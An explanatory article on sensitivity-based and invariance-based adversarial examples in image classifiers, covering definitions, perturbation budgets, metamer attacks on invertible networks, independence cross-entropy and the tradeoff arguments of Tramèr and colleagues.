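# Sensitivity-based and invariance-based adversarial examples

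## The two kinds of error and how they are defined

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign each picture one label from a fixed list. Adding noise too faint for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Christian Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to this in 2013, and most research since then has dealt with the same kind of error, in which the label changes even though the picture still shows the same thing.

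A classifier can also make the reverse error. Someone redraws a handwritten 3 until people read it as a 5, but the classifier still returns 3. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) called such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*. Excessive invariance is a model's failure to respond to changes that matter for its task. The noisy photograph is a sensitivity-based adversarial example because the model responds to a change that does not matter.

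Telling the two kinds of error apart requires a correct label for the altered picture. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call the source of this label the labelling oracle, O. For any input x, O(x) is either one of the classes or ⊥, which means that x fits none of them. For handwritten digits, the oracle is in practice the majority judgement of a group of human labellers. The classifier, f, cannot return ⊥, so it must assign a class to every input, even a scribble.

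### Distances and budgets

An attacker with unlimited freedom could swap one picture for another, so researchers usually limit how far the altered input may be from the original. They use three distances, which a four-pixel image can illustrate. Suppose 0 is black, 1 is white, and an attacker changes the image (0, 0, 1, 1) to (0.3, 0, 0.6, 1). The ℓ0 distance is the number of pixels changed, which is 2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any one pixel, which is 0.4. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

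If the attacker instead moves every pixel a quarter of the way towards the opposite value, the image becomes (0.25, 0.25, 0.75, 0.75). The ℓ2 distance is again 0.5, but the ℓ0 distance doubles to 4 and the ℓ∞ distance drops to 0.25.

The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 allows the overall greying but not the two-pixel change, while an ℓ0 budget of 2 allows the two-pixel change but not the greying. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, each image has 28 by 28 pixels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 lets an attacker shift all 784 of them by up to 0.3 at once. None of these distances depends on what the picture shows.

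### Training and scoring within a budget

Adversarial training is the most common defence. For each training image x with label y, it searches within the budget for the perturbation δ that maximises the model's loss (a numerical measure of how wrong its output is). It then adjusts the model to reduce the loss on x + δ, still treating y as the right answer. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), a paper on explaining what image classifiers respond to, gives the usual objective, which is to find the parameters θ that minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y; θ) over training pairs (x, y), where the maximum is over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. Trying every δ is impossible, so the usual approximation, projected gradient descent, takes repeated small steps in a direction that raises the loss and moves the result back within the budget whenever it leaves.

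Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, since a better search might find a perturbation that the training missed. A certified defence proves mathematically that the prediction stays constant within a stated distance of given inputs. Tramèr and colleagues examine an MNIST model with a certificate for 87% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, which means that no perturbation within that budget can change the prediction from the original label on those images.

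Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that a model still gives their original label. Tramèr and colleagues define its complement, robust error, as the fraction of pairs (x, y) for which some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + Δ) ≠ y. Testing with a particular attack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, because the attack may fail to find a perturbation that exists, while a certificate gives a lower bound.

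The training objective, the certificate and the score all use y, the label of the original image. This is sound as long as changes within the budget preserve the true class, so that O(x + Δ) = O(x). *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) calls this assumption "truth proximity". It is reasonable for faint noise on a photograph but doubtful for an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4. With a budget of 0.5, an attacker could turn every image in the collection into the same uniform grey, so the assumption must fail by that point.

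### Definitions in symbols

Tramèr and colleagues start from an input x that the classifier gets right, so that f(x) = O(x) = y, and define:

- a sensitivity-based adversarial example within ε as an x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x*) ≠ f(x);
- an invariance-based adversarial example within ε as an x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x*) = f(x), where O(x*) ≠ O(x) and O(x*) ≠ ⊥.

The definition of sensitivity-based examples does not include O(x*), because it assumes that the true label is unchanged. If that assumption holds for every change within ε, invariance-based examples occur only at larger distances. If it does not, both kinds of error can occur within ε. Tramèr and colleagues built invariance-based examples of digits within values of ε that researchers had treated as safe. They attribute the problem to "distance-oracle misalignment", where some input of another class is closer to x than some input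 of x's own class.

When the true class can change, we have to track both whether it changed and whether the prediction changed. The table lists the possible outcomes for a 3 that the model labels correctly. The case where both change needs two rows.

| True class | Prediction | Example | What has happened | Robust accuracy counts it as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Still a 3, labelled 3 | Correct | Success |
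| Same | Changed | Still a 3, labelled 8 | Sensitivity-based adversarial example | Failure |
| Changed | Same | Now a 5, labelled 3 | Invariance-based adversarial example | Success |
| Changed | Changed | Now a 5, labelled 5 | Correct: the model followed the new class | Failure |
| Changed | Changed | Now a 5, labelled 8 | Wrong in a new way | Failure |

Robust accuracy correctly scores both rows where the class stays the same. Where the class changes, it counts the invariance error as correct and the correct answer as an error. (With only two classes, the last row is empty, because a prediction that changes along with the true class must match the new class.) The alternative is human-label accuracy, the share of altered inputs that a model labels as people label them after the alteration. It scores every row correctly but requires people to label every altered image.

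Researchers disagree about where the last row belongs. Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) required only that the prediction change and be wrong, so a 5 labelled 8 counts as a sensitivity error. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) added the condition O(x*) = O(x), which left the case in neither category. Read literally, the wording of Tramèr and colleagues is broader and covers even a 5 that the model correctly labels 5. These differences don't matter when the perturbation budget is too small to change the true class.

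Much of the variation between definitions comes from what they compare the new prediction with. Diochnos and colleagues sort the literature into three definitions, which compare it with the old prediction, f(x), the old true class, O(x), or the new true class, O(x*). If the model classified the original input correctly, the old prediction and the old true class are the same, and comparing with either gives the sensitivity definition above. Comparing with the new true class catches all three kinds of mistake in the table. Diochnos and colleagues argue for this definition because it alone guarantees that the altered input is misclassified. It seems clearly better than the others, but few people use it. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) gives the practical reason that altered inputs normally come without labels.

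### The earlier definition, without a bound

The 2018 definition of invariance-based examples had no budget, and it covered the network's internal layers as well as its final label. A neural network computes in layers, each turning one list of numbers into another. The last list, the logits, holds one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. Jacobsen and colleagues let G stand for the network up to some hidden layer, up to the logits, or all the way to the final label. An invariance-based adversarial example is then any x* with G(x*) = G(x) and O(x*) ≠ O(x).

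The choice of G matters a lot. The network can give two images the same label but different scores, in which case its output still reflects some difference between them. But if the two images produce identical values at a hidden layer, everything computed afterwards is identical too, and no change to the later layers could separate them.

Without a perturbation budget, though, the same misclassified image can count as either error, depending on which image it is compared with. Suppose people label an image x* as 5 and the model labels it 3. Compared with x₁, another 5 that the model classifies correctly, x* has the same true class but a different prediction (O(x*) = O(x₁) and f(x*) ≠ f(x₁)), so it is a sensitivity error. Compared with x₂, a 3 that the model classifies correctly, x* has a different true class but the same prediction (O(x*) ≠ O(x₂) and f(x*) = f(x₂)), so it is an invariance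 error. Jacobsen and colleagues call this change of reference point the key difference between the two notions, and treat them as two directions from which to search for a model's failures. This is reasonable, because a search that starts from 5s and looks for changes in the prediction may never find an image that is easy to reach from a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues considered only the model's final label and restored the limit on perturbation size. They point out that without this limit the attack is trivial. To attack an 8, one could search the test set for any unmodified digit of another class that the model labels 8. Such a digit is an ordinary misclassification, unrelated to the original 8.

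With a budget ε, the type of error again depends on the starting image. Suppose x*, the 5 labelled 3, lies 0.2 from a correctly labelled 5 and 0.6 from the nearest correctly labelled 3. At ε = 0.3, x* is only a sensitivity-based example. If there were also a correctly labelled 3 within 0.3 of x*, it would be both types, and the assumption that small changes keep the true class would be false for that 3.

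### A classifier that never changes its answer

Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated in their 2019 paper that stability alone proves very little, using a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. No perturbation changes its prediction, so it has no sensitivity-based adversarial examples and can trivially be certified at any radius. But it also gives that answer to images of every other class, which makes it as vulnerable as possible to invariance-based attacks. On a test set with ten equally common classes, it would have 10% robust accuracy at every perturbation budget.

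Nobody would deploy such a classifier, and its poor accuracy is immediately obvious. Jacobsen and colleagues conclude that accuracy, sensitivity and invariance all need to be monitored, whereas discussions usually cover only the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. They add that sensitivity and invariance need not change together. If a classifier multiplies its input by a matrix, the matrix's largest singular value (its greatest stretching factor) determines how strongly a small change can affect the output. Its smallest singular value, and the directions the matrix maps to zero, determine which changes have no effect. In general, either property can be altered without altering the other.

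By the usual test of robustness, a perfect classifier can score worse than a constant one. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) considers strings of bits whose true class depends on whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true class, and a perfect classifier changes its answer accordingly. If an adversary may flip one bit, the perfect classifier therefore fails on every input by the usual test, which the paper calls "constant in the ball". A classifier that always answers "odd" has 50% robust accuracy by the same test if all strings are equally likely. The paper prefers a test it calls "exact in the ball", which compares the prediction with the new true class, and the perfect classifier never fails it.

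### Other names for the same errors

Both papers by Jacobsen and colleagues use the older name "perturbation-based" for sensitivity-based examples. The name is slightly misleading because invariance-based examples are usually perturbations too.

Language researchers use different terms. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, test dialogue systems with "Should-Not-Change" edits, such as paraphrases, and "Should-Change" edits, such as turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee". A system that offers coffee both times is over-stable, or too invariant. Researchers on reading comprehension call the same error "undersensitivity". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, found the existing names confusing and proposed "fickle" for sensitivity-based examples and "obstinate" for invariance-based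 ones. Their definitions specify whether the true label changes in each case, and use a set of permitted word substitutions instead of a numerical distance.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, use the term "overstability" to explain an error that the definitions above class as a sensitivity error. They add a distracting sentence to a passage about the quarterback Peyton Manning, which also mentions John Elway as the previous holder of an age record. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the model switches its answer from Elway to the man in the added sentence. This is a sensitivity error because the model's answer changes while the correct answer is still Elway. Jia and Liang use "overstability" for what they see as the cause, which is that the model fails to distinguish a sentence that answers the question from one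 that merely shares words with it.

*A New Type of Adversarial Examples* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reverses the usual limit on distance by requiring the altered image to lie at least a given distance from the original while the model's answer stays the same. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) ran attacks of this sort on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. At an ℓ2 distance of 16, the attacked network gave every altered image its original label, while a separately trained network, used as a stand-in for a human viewer, recognised only 48.5% of them. A pilot with five people gave results in the same direction, but so small a sample is weak evidence about human vision.

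These images mostly turn into coloured noise. The oracle labels them ⊥ (no class), and the definition of Tramèr and colleagues excludes them because there is no new class for the model to miss. A classifier that must always name a class has no correct answer for noise, whereas it has one for a 3 redrawn as a 5. It is still fair to criticise the network for remaining confident about noise.

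## Images given new content while a network's output stays exactly the same

The 2018 definition of an invariance-based example requires two images of different classes that produce identical values inside a network. Such pairs are hard to find in an ordinary classifier, because each layer discards information and nobody can easily list all the images that produce the same output. In 2018, Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem by building a classifier that discards no information, so they could run it backwards from an output to an image.

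### A network that runs backwards

An invertible network turns an input into another list of numbers, and we can undo this exactly. A common type of layer splits its input into two halves, a and b. It leaves a unchanged and replaces b with b + t(a), where t is any neural network. If a = 2, b = 5 and t(2) = 3, the layer outputs (2, 8). To reverse it, we read off a = 2, compute t(2) = 3 again, and subtract 3 from 8 to recover 5. We never have to invert t, so it can be as complicated as we like. The next layer changes the other half, and a long stack of such layers mixes all the numbers.

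Jacobsen and colleagues call their version a fully invertible RevNet, or fi-RevNet. It maps an image x to F(x) = (z_s, z_n), where z_s holds the logits, one for each class, and z_n holds everything else. Only z_s determines the label. For a 784-pixel digit and ten classes, z_s has 10 numbers and z_n has 774. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a picture of the usual size (224 by 224 pixels in three colours) has 150,528 numbers, of which z_s would take up 1,000.

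The subscripts in z_s and z_n stand for "semantic" and "nuisance". The hope is that z_s contains whatever makes a digit a 3, while z_n contains its slant and thickness.

The fi-RevNet was a respectable classifier for its time. Its top-1 error on ImageNet (the share of images for which its highest-scoring class is wrong) was 29.5%, compared with about 30% for ResNet-18, a small standard network, and about 24% for the larger ResNet-50.

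### Swapping the unused part

The attack takes z_s from one image and z_n from another, and runs the network backwards on the combination:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s from image 1, z_n from image 2).

"Met" is short for metamer, a term from vision science for physically different stimuli that look the same to an observer, which here is the classifier. The attack requires no search, only one forward pass for each image and one pass through the inverse of F. Because F is invertible, x_met has exactly the same 1,000 logits as image 1, so the classifier's confidence is also the same.

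Combining the z_s of an upright 3 with the z_n of a slanted 5 gives a 5, whereas it would give a slanted 3 if z_s held the class and z_n the style. On both MNIST and ImageNet, the metamers looked like the image that supplied z_n, and the image that supplied the logits had little visible influence. An attacker could therefore combine the logits of almost any image with the content of almost any other.

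Any function that reduces 150,528 numbers to 1,000 logits must give a vast number of inputs the same logits. Those inputs could all have been meaningless noise, so it is surprising that they include recognisable pictures of other classes and that the attack finds them so easily.

Jacobsen and colleagues also tried a simpler problem, telling which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. They plotted the network's decisions in the plane containing a point and its metamer, and found a path from one sphere to the other along which the decision never changed. A second classifier, trained on z_n alone, detected the change, so the information was still in the part of the network that the first classifier did not use. On MNIST, a classifier trained on z_n identified the digits even better than the logits did.

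Few people use invertible networks, though, so this could be specific to their design. To check, Jacobsen and colleagues attacked ResNet-152, an ordinary ImageNet network. It cannot run backwards, so they used gradient descent to adjust an image until its logits came close to those of an image from another class. The adjusted images still showed their original content. Their logits matched the other image's only approximately, whereas the match in the fi-RevNet was exact.

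This answers the objection that only invertible networks have such images, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Many sensitivity attacks also work by making small changes to an image to steer it towards a chosen output. The adjusted image has the same content as the one the search started from but a different prediction, so compared with that starting image it is a sensitivity error. The fi-RevNet's metamers can be read the same way, because they look so much like the image that supplied z_n. But with the fi-RevNet we can also inspect z_n and find the class information that the classifier failed to use, which we can't do with ResNet-152 because it has no z_n.

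### Why ordinary training allows it

Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. Their argument uses mutual information, I(y; z), which measures how much our uncertainty about the label y falls when we learn z. Before we learn z, that uncertainty is H(y), which is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, for ten equally common digits.

Since F is invertible, z_s and z_n together contain exactly the same information as x. The chain rule for mutual information then gives

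I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

The last term is the extra information about the label that z_n gives to someone who already knows z_s.

Cross-entropy is the average of −log q(y | z_s), where q is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. It can never fall below H(y | z_s), the uncertainty about y that remains when we know z_s. Because I(y; z_s) = H(y) − H(y | z_s), it follows that

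I(y; z_s) ≥ H(y) − cross-entropy.

Reducing the loss raises the lower bound on the information z_s contains about the label. At a loss of zero, z_s determines the label, so I(y; z_s) = H(y) and I(y; z_n | z_s) = 0.

This only means that z_n adds no information about the label beyond what z_s contains. On its own, z_n might still determine the label completely. Suppose every training image has a white dot whose position depends on the digit, so that the dot and the digit's shape each give the label. If z_s records only the dot, the loss can still reach zero with the shape entirely in z_n, and it then does nothing to move the shape into z_s. When the dot is removed, z_s no longer contains any information about the label, but z_n still contains the shape. In the equation, all the information has moved from the first term to the second.

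We can also apply the chain rule in the other order:

I(y; x) = I(y; z_n) + I(y; z_s | z_n).

Ordinary training does nothing to reduce I(y; z_n). If it were zero, the second term would have to account for all the information about the label. In the example with the dot, the network could no longer leave the shape in z_n. Jacobsen and colleagues propose a loss based on this idea.

### Independence cross-entropy

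The new loss adds a second classifier, D, which tries to read the label from z_n. The two are trained against each other, with D trying to succeed and the network F trying to make it fail:

min over F, max over D, of [cross-entropy of z_s − cross-entropy of D(z_n)].

If z_n reveals the digit, a good D can bring its own cross-entropy close to zero. If z_n reveals nothing, D can do no better than give each of the ten equally common classes a probability of 1/10, for a cross-entropy of 3.32 bits. F is trained to raise D's cross-entropy towards that figure. Because F is invertible, it can't delete the shape of the digit from z_n as an ordinary network could, so it has to move the shape into z_s, where the main classifier can use it. Jacobsen and colleagues also add a likelihood term that stabilises training and encourages z_s and z_n to be statistically independent.

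D's failure does not prove that z_n is uninformative, since z_n might still encode the label in a form that D can't decode. The metamer attack provides a separate check. After the network was trained on MNIST with the new loss, changing z_n altered a digit's style but no longer turned it into another digit. Test error was about the same as with ordinary cross-entropy.

A theorem in the paper states when this protection should survive a change in the data. Write D₀ for the training distribution and D₁ for the shifted one. The theorem assumes that:

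- training has fully succeeded, so that I(y; z_n) = 0 under D₀;
- the shift does not make z_n more informative, so that I(y; z_n) under D₁ is no greater than under D₀;
- under D₁, I(y; z_s | z_n) ≤ I(y; z_s), which means that knowing z_n does not make z_s more informative about the label.

Under these assumptions, z_s contains all the label information in the shifted images. Mutual information is never negative, so the first two assumptions make I(y; z_n) zero under D₁ as well. The chain rule then gives I(y; x) = I(y; z_s | z_n), which by the third assumption is at most I(y; z_s). But z_s is computed from x and can't contain more information about y than x does, so I(y; x) = I(y; z_s).

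The theorem relies heavily on the second assumption, which rules out any shift that makes a previously irrelevant property predictive. If stroke thickness had nothing to do with the label in training but did afterwards, z_n could contain new label information and the theorem would no longer apply. The third assumption rules out cases where the label depends on a combination of z_s and z_n, such as whether a bit in one matches a bit in the other.

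Even when all three assumptions hold, the theorem guarantees only that z_s remains informative about the class, not that the classifier is accurate. A shift could change which values of z_s go with which class while leaving z_s perfectly informative. A classifier fitted to the old relationship could then get every answer wrong.

### Planting a cue and taking it away

To test the loss, Jacobsen and colleagues built shiftMNIST, a benchmark based on the white dot problem. In the binary version, each training digit comes with a single extra pixel whose location encodes the class, and this pixel is absent at test time. In the texture version, each class has its own type of background texture during training, but the digits get random textures at test time. A network can classify the training images perfectly by using the digit, the cue or both, but only the digit indicates the class at test time.

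The table gives the error rates at test time. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would be wrong 90% of the time.

| Network | Training loss | Error without the pixel cue | Error with shuffled textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.80% | 87.83% |
| fi-RevNet | Cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| fi-RevNet | Independence cross-entropy | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The ResNet trained on textures did barely better than guessing, although the digits were clearly legible. Independence cross-entropy helped in both versions, but by less than the paper's headline figure. Jacobsen and colleagues give their largest improvement as 38.33 percentage points (the error rates in their table differ by 39.07). That figure compares a ResNet trained with ordinary cross-entropy to a fi-RevNet trained with the new loss, so the architecture changes as well as the loss.

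Changing only the loss reduces the error on the binary version by 22.36 points, from 57.09% to 34.73%. Using a fi-RevNet instead of a ResNet accounts for the other 16.71 points of the improvement. On the texture version, the new loss accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement, 13.72 points compared with 14.12 for the architecture. Even with both changes, the network still misreads 60% of the clearly legible digits in the texture version. The theorem's first assumption, that training removes all label information from z_n, may not have held on these data.

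The experiments also leave open how the new loss affects sensitivity-based errors. Jacobsen and colleagues set no limit on perturbation size for their metamers and did not report how networks trained with independence cross-entropy perform under small perturbations that preserve the class. The networks might have become more sensitive as they became less invariant. The researchers tested the loss only on versions of MNIST.

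### Which cue the network uses

The cross-entropy argument explains why a network can ignore the digit when a dot gives the same answer, but not why it relies on the dot, since a network that used only the digit would have an equally low loss. Wolff and Wolff (2022) make this criticism in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* and offer an answer. They repeated the binary shiftMNIST experiment with a ResNet-20 and found the same failure when they trained on the full range of handwritten digits. They then restricted the training set to the digits closest to their class average, as measured inside a network trained on ordinary MNIST.

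As the training digits became more uniform, the network relied more on the digit and less on the pixel, and its accuracy when tested on the pixel alone fell. When Wolff and Wolff kept only training digits within 5% of the class average, the network classified ordinary test digits fairly accurately. At intermediate levels of variety, it needed both the digit and the pixel to answer accurately.

Their explanation is that networks rely more on features that cover many pixels and vary little within a class. A dot covers the smallest possible area, but it is in the same place for every 3, while handwritten 3s vary a great deal. This seems plausible, and it means the same loss can produce very different degrees of invariance depending on the data.

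A network's later reliance on a cue may also depend on how reliably the cue predicted the label early in training. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) tests this hypothesis, including with textures planted on CIFAR-10 photographs, a harder setting than textures behind digits.

Researchers now usually discuss such failures as "shortcut learning". *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term for a proposed common cause of many problems in deep learning. The term covers more than invariance. A network that relies on a dot is too invariant to the digit and also too sensitive to the dot, since moving the dot would change its answer even though the digit stayed the same.

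### Later work on the same idea

Invertible classifiers can still be sensitive to small perturbations. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trained invertible networks to estimate how probable an image is for each class. The network labels an image with the class that makes it most probable, and it can reject an image that is improbable for every class. Their best models correctly classified 99.3% of MNIST digits and 84.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs.

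They then ran an attack designed both to change the label and to get past the rejection step. It starts from a real image of the wrong class and moves towards the image under attack. On MNIST it never succeeded within an ℓ2 distance of 1.5, although a different, gradient-based attack succeeded on 14% to 17% of digits. On CIFAR-10 it always succeeded within a distance of only 33/255, or about 0.13. Fetaya and colleagues suggest that the results differ because of the images the attack passes through. The MNIST models assigned a much lower probability to a blend of two digits than to a real digit, but the CIFAR-10 models assigned a higher probability to blends of two photographs than to real photographs.

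They trace part of the problem to the training objective, which rewards the network for modelling the whole image. Identifying which of ten classes an image belongs to takes at most log₂ 10 bits, while describing the whole image takes thousands. A network can therefore model images well while capturing little about their class. Independence cross-entropy is a different loss that explicitly penalizes misclassification, so the results don't establish how well it would have worked. But they do show that keeping all the information in an image is not enough to make a classifier robust, and that success on MNIST may not carry over to photographs.

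Jeong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Multiple Reliability Measures via Nuisance-extended Information Bottleneck*, kept the second classifier but dropped the invertible network, which they considered hard to scale. Their encoder splits an image into z and z_n, and a decoder reconstructs the image from the two together. Like invertibility in the original, this discourages the encoder from deleting information. A small network learns to predict the label from z_n, and the encoder learns to push that network's predictions towards equal probabilities for every class.

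On CIFAR-10 photographs with the most severe level of artificial damage, such as fog or noise, the method reduced the error from 26.5% with ordinary training to 19.5%. The gains on ImageNet were smaller. One model's error on sketches of the ImageNet classes fell from 80.3% to 77.7%, while its error on ordinary images did not change. On CIFAR-10, combining the method with a standard certification technique gave a certified accuracy of 56.8% at a radius of 0.1, compared with 39.6% for a related method that does not model z_n.

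The second classifier seems to contribute only a little to the improvement. When Jeong and colleagues removed its loss from one version of the model, the error on damaged CIFAR-10 images rose from 23.3% to 24.1%. Removing the reconstruction loss instead raised it to 29.2%. These tests measure sensitivity errors, because fog, noise and a change of drawing style leave the true class unchanged. The gains therefore don't show whether the model's prediction would change if someone turned the object into something else.

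## Why no fixed perturbation budget prevents both errors

A model that resists every small, class-preserving perturbation can still fail on class-changing ones. Jacobsen and colleagues showed this in their 2019 paper, using the two concentric spheres from their earlier work. This time they chose a classifier with a known flaw, so they could work out exactly which attacks would expose it.

### Two spheres and ten missing coordinates

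The inner sphere has radius 1, the outer sphere has radius 1.3, and both lie in a space of 500 dimensions. A classifier can separate them perfectly by comparing a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. The flawed classifier computes this distance using only the first 490 coordinates. Its threshold, b, is halfway between the largest value it computes for any inner training point and the smallest for any outer one. With about a thousand training points on each sphere, b is about 1.13.

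The missing coordinates hardly ever matter for a random point. On average they contain 2% of the point's squared length, so the classifier measures a length of about 0.99 for a typical inner point and 1.29 for a typical outer one. It misclassifies an outer point only if those ten coordinates contain more than about 24% of the point's squared length, twelve times the average. Random sampling almost never produces such a point, so the classifier scores nearly 100% on test data.

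But an attacker can construct one by taking a typical outer point, shrinking its first 490 coordinates until their length falls just below 1.13, and stretching the other ten until the total length is 1.3 again. The point is still on the outer sphere, but the classifier now assigns it to the inner one, which is a sensitivity error. The total change is about 0.49.

The same attack fails on inner points. The classifier measures only part of a point's length, so its measurement for a point on the inner sphere is never more than 1. That is below the threshold, so it classifies every inner point correctly.

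Inner points are vulnerable to an invariance attack instead. The attacker leaves the first 490 coordinates alone and stretches the last ten until the total length reaches 1.3. The point is now on the outer sphere, but the classifier measures the same value and still labels it "inner". This takes a change of about 0.70. An attacker who only needs the classifier's label to stay the same can also lengthen the first 490 coordinates to just under the threshold, which reduces the change to about 0.52. Outer points are safe from invariance attacks because the altered point would have to land on the inner sphere, where the classifier makes no mistakes.

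Both attacks lead to the same misclassified region of the outer sphere, but from different starting points. Someone who ran only sensitivity attacks on only inner points would find no errors. Jacobsen and colleagues warn that an unbalanced test set makes failures easier to overlook, since each sphere is immune to one of the attacks.

All of these errors come from the ten missing coordinates, and a classifier that measured all 500 would make none of them. Tramèr and colleagues argue more generally that the problem comes from the training objective.

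### The argument from misaligned distances

Their argument starts from the distance used to set the budget. They call a distance aligned with the labelling oracle O if, for every input x, all inputs of the same class are closer to x than any input of another class. In symbols, dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂) whenever O(x) = O(x₁) = y and O(x₂) ≠ y. If this fails for some x, x₁ and x₂, the distance is misaligned.

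In an ImageNet example from Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), adding barely perceptible noise to a photograph of a tennis ball moves it an ℓ2 distance of 24.3, while replacing the ball with a strawberry moves it only 23.2. They concede that the photograph is ambiguous because it shows two objects. Tramèr and colleagues replace a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and show that random noise of the same size leaves the bird intact. They expect such cases in any collection of images with small objects, because covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

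They define the label-changing distance as

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) ∉ {y, ⊥} }.

Let x₂ be the closest input of another class, at distance ε*(x). Suppose the distance is misaligned at x, so that some x₁ of x's own class lies further away than x₂. There are then two cases for a model trained to be robust around x:

- If ε is below ε*(x), neither x₁ nor x₂ is within the budget. Training around x puts no constraint on x₁, so the model may misclassify it, which is a sensitivity error.
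- If ε is above ε*(x), x₂ is within the budget. A model that is robust at x gives x₂ the label y, which is an invariance error.

Tramèr and colleagues put ε = ε*(x) in the first case. But their definition of robust error allows perturbations of size exactly ε, so x₂ is already within the budget and ε = ε*(x) belongs in the second case.

For example, suppose the true class of a point in the plane is the sign of its first coordinate. Under ℓ∞ distance, the points within the budget around x = (0.5, 0) form a square centred on x. The class changes when the first coordinate passes zero, so ε*(x) is 0.5.

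With a budget of 0.4, the first coordinate can range from 0.1 to 0.9 and the second from −0.4 to 0.4. Every point in this square is positive, so requiring robustness at x does not force an error. But the point (0.5, 0.9), which lies outside the square, is positive too. A model that answers "positive" only when the first coordinate is above 0 and the second is below 0.5 is robust at x but misclassifies this point.

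With a budget of 0.6, the square reaches (−0.1, 0), which is negative, but a model that is robust at x must classify it as positive. The square still doesn't cover (0.5, 0.9), so the model may now make both errors. Covering that point requires a budget of 0.9, but the square then reaches (−0.4, 0) and includes a larger number of negative points.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument is much weaker for small budgets. When the budget is below ε*(x), a sensitivity error is possible but not inevitable. Other training points have their own squares, and with a budget of 0.4, the square around a training point at (0.5, 0.7) would cover (0.5, 0.9). If the training data filled the region where the first coordinate is at least 0.5 or at most −0.5, robustness within 0.4 would guarantee the correct label everywhere except where the first coordinate is between −0.1 and 0.1. The risk of sensitivity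 errors therefore depends on how well the training data cover each class and how the model generalises between training points.

When the perturbation budget exceeds ε*(x), any model that is robust at x must make the error, because it gives the same answer throughout a region that contains two classes. A model can avoid the error only by not being robust at x, and a model with low average robust error can do this for only a few inputs.

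A classifier identical to the oracle makes neither error, whatever the budget, so the argument also doesn't imply that every classifier makes one of them. The training objective still penalises this classifier when ε is greater than ε*(x). For example, the classifier correctly answers "negative" at (−0.1, 0), but with a budget of 0.6 the objective counts that answer as a failure at x.

A perfect classifier can even have a higher robust error than a constant one, as with the odd-or-even bit strings of Gourdeau and colleagues. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (Chowdhury and Urner, 2021) shows that a constant classifier can even have the lowest robust error possible. In its example, two equally common points from different classes lie less than r apart. With r as the budget, the perfect classifier has a robust error of 100% and a constant one has 50%, which no classifier can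 improve on. More data or better optimisation would not help, because the classifier that minimises the objective is the wrong one.

Chowdhury and Urner also show when a fixed budget does little harm. For a budget r, let Φ(r) be the share of the data that lies within r of the most accurate possible classifier's boundary. If Φ(r) is at most 1% and each input has a definite label, that classifier and the one with the lowest robust error disagree on at most 1% of the data. But Chowdhury and Urner also construct a problem with a clear gap between the classes in which the two classifiers disagree on half the data as soon as r exceeds its safe value.

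A budget that is safe for the whole dataset can still be much too small for most of it. In one example, (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9) belong to one class, and (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2) belong to the other. The two points on the left are only 0.2 apart, so a fixed radius can't exceed 0.1 without their perturbation regions overlapping. A horizontal boundary at height 1 is at least 0.1 from every point, as this radius requires. But it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), even though the nearest point of the other class on that side is 1.1 away. A boundary that curved upwards on the right would be safer, but the objective with radius 0.1 doesn't favour it over the horizontal one. Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) suspected the same difficulty with handwritten digits, because some pairs of classes were easier to attack than others.

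### Why not choose a better distance?

An aligned distance would remove the dilemma, because a budget just short of the distance to the nearest input of another class would cover x's entire class. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as constructing a classifier that always agrees with the oracle. Their proof shows how to construct each from the other.

Suppose we have an aligned distance. Choose one labelled example of each class, and give any new input x the label of the example closest to it. If x belongs to class y, alignment guarantees that the example of class y is closer than all the others, so the label is always right. A single example per class is enough. (Tramèr and colleagues reach this step through limits of sequences, but it follows directly from the definition.)

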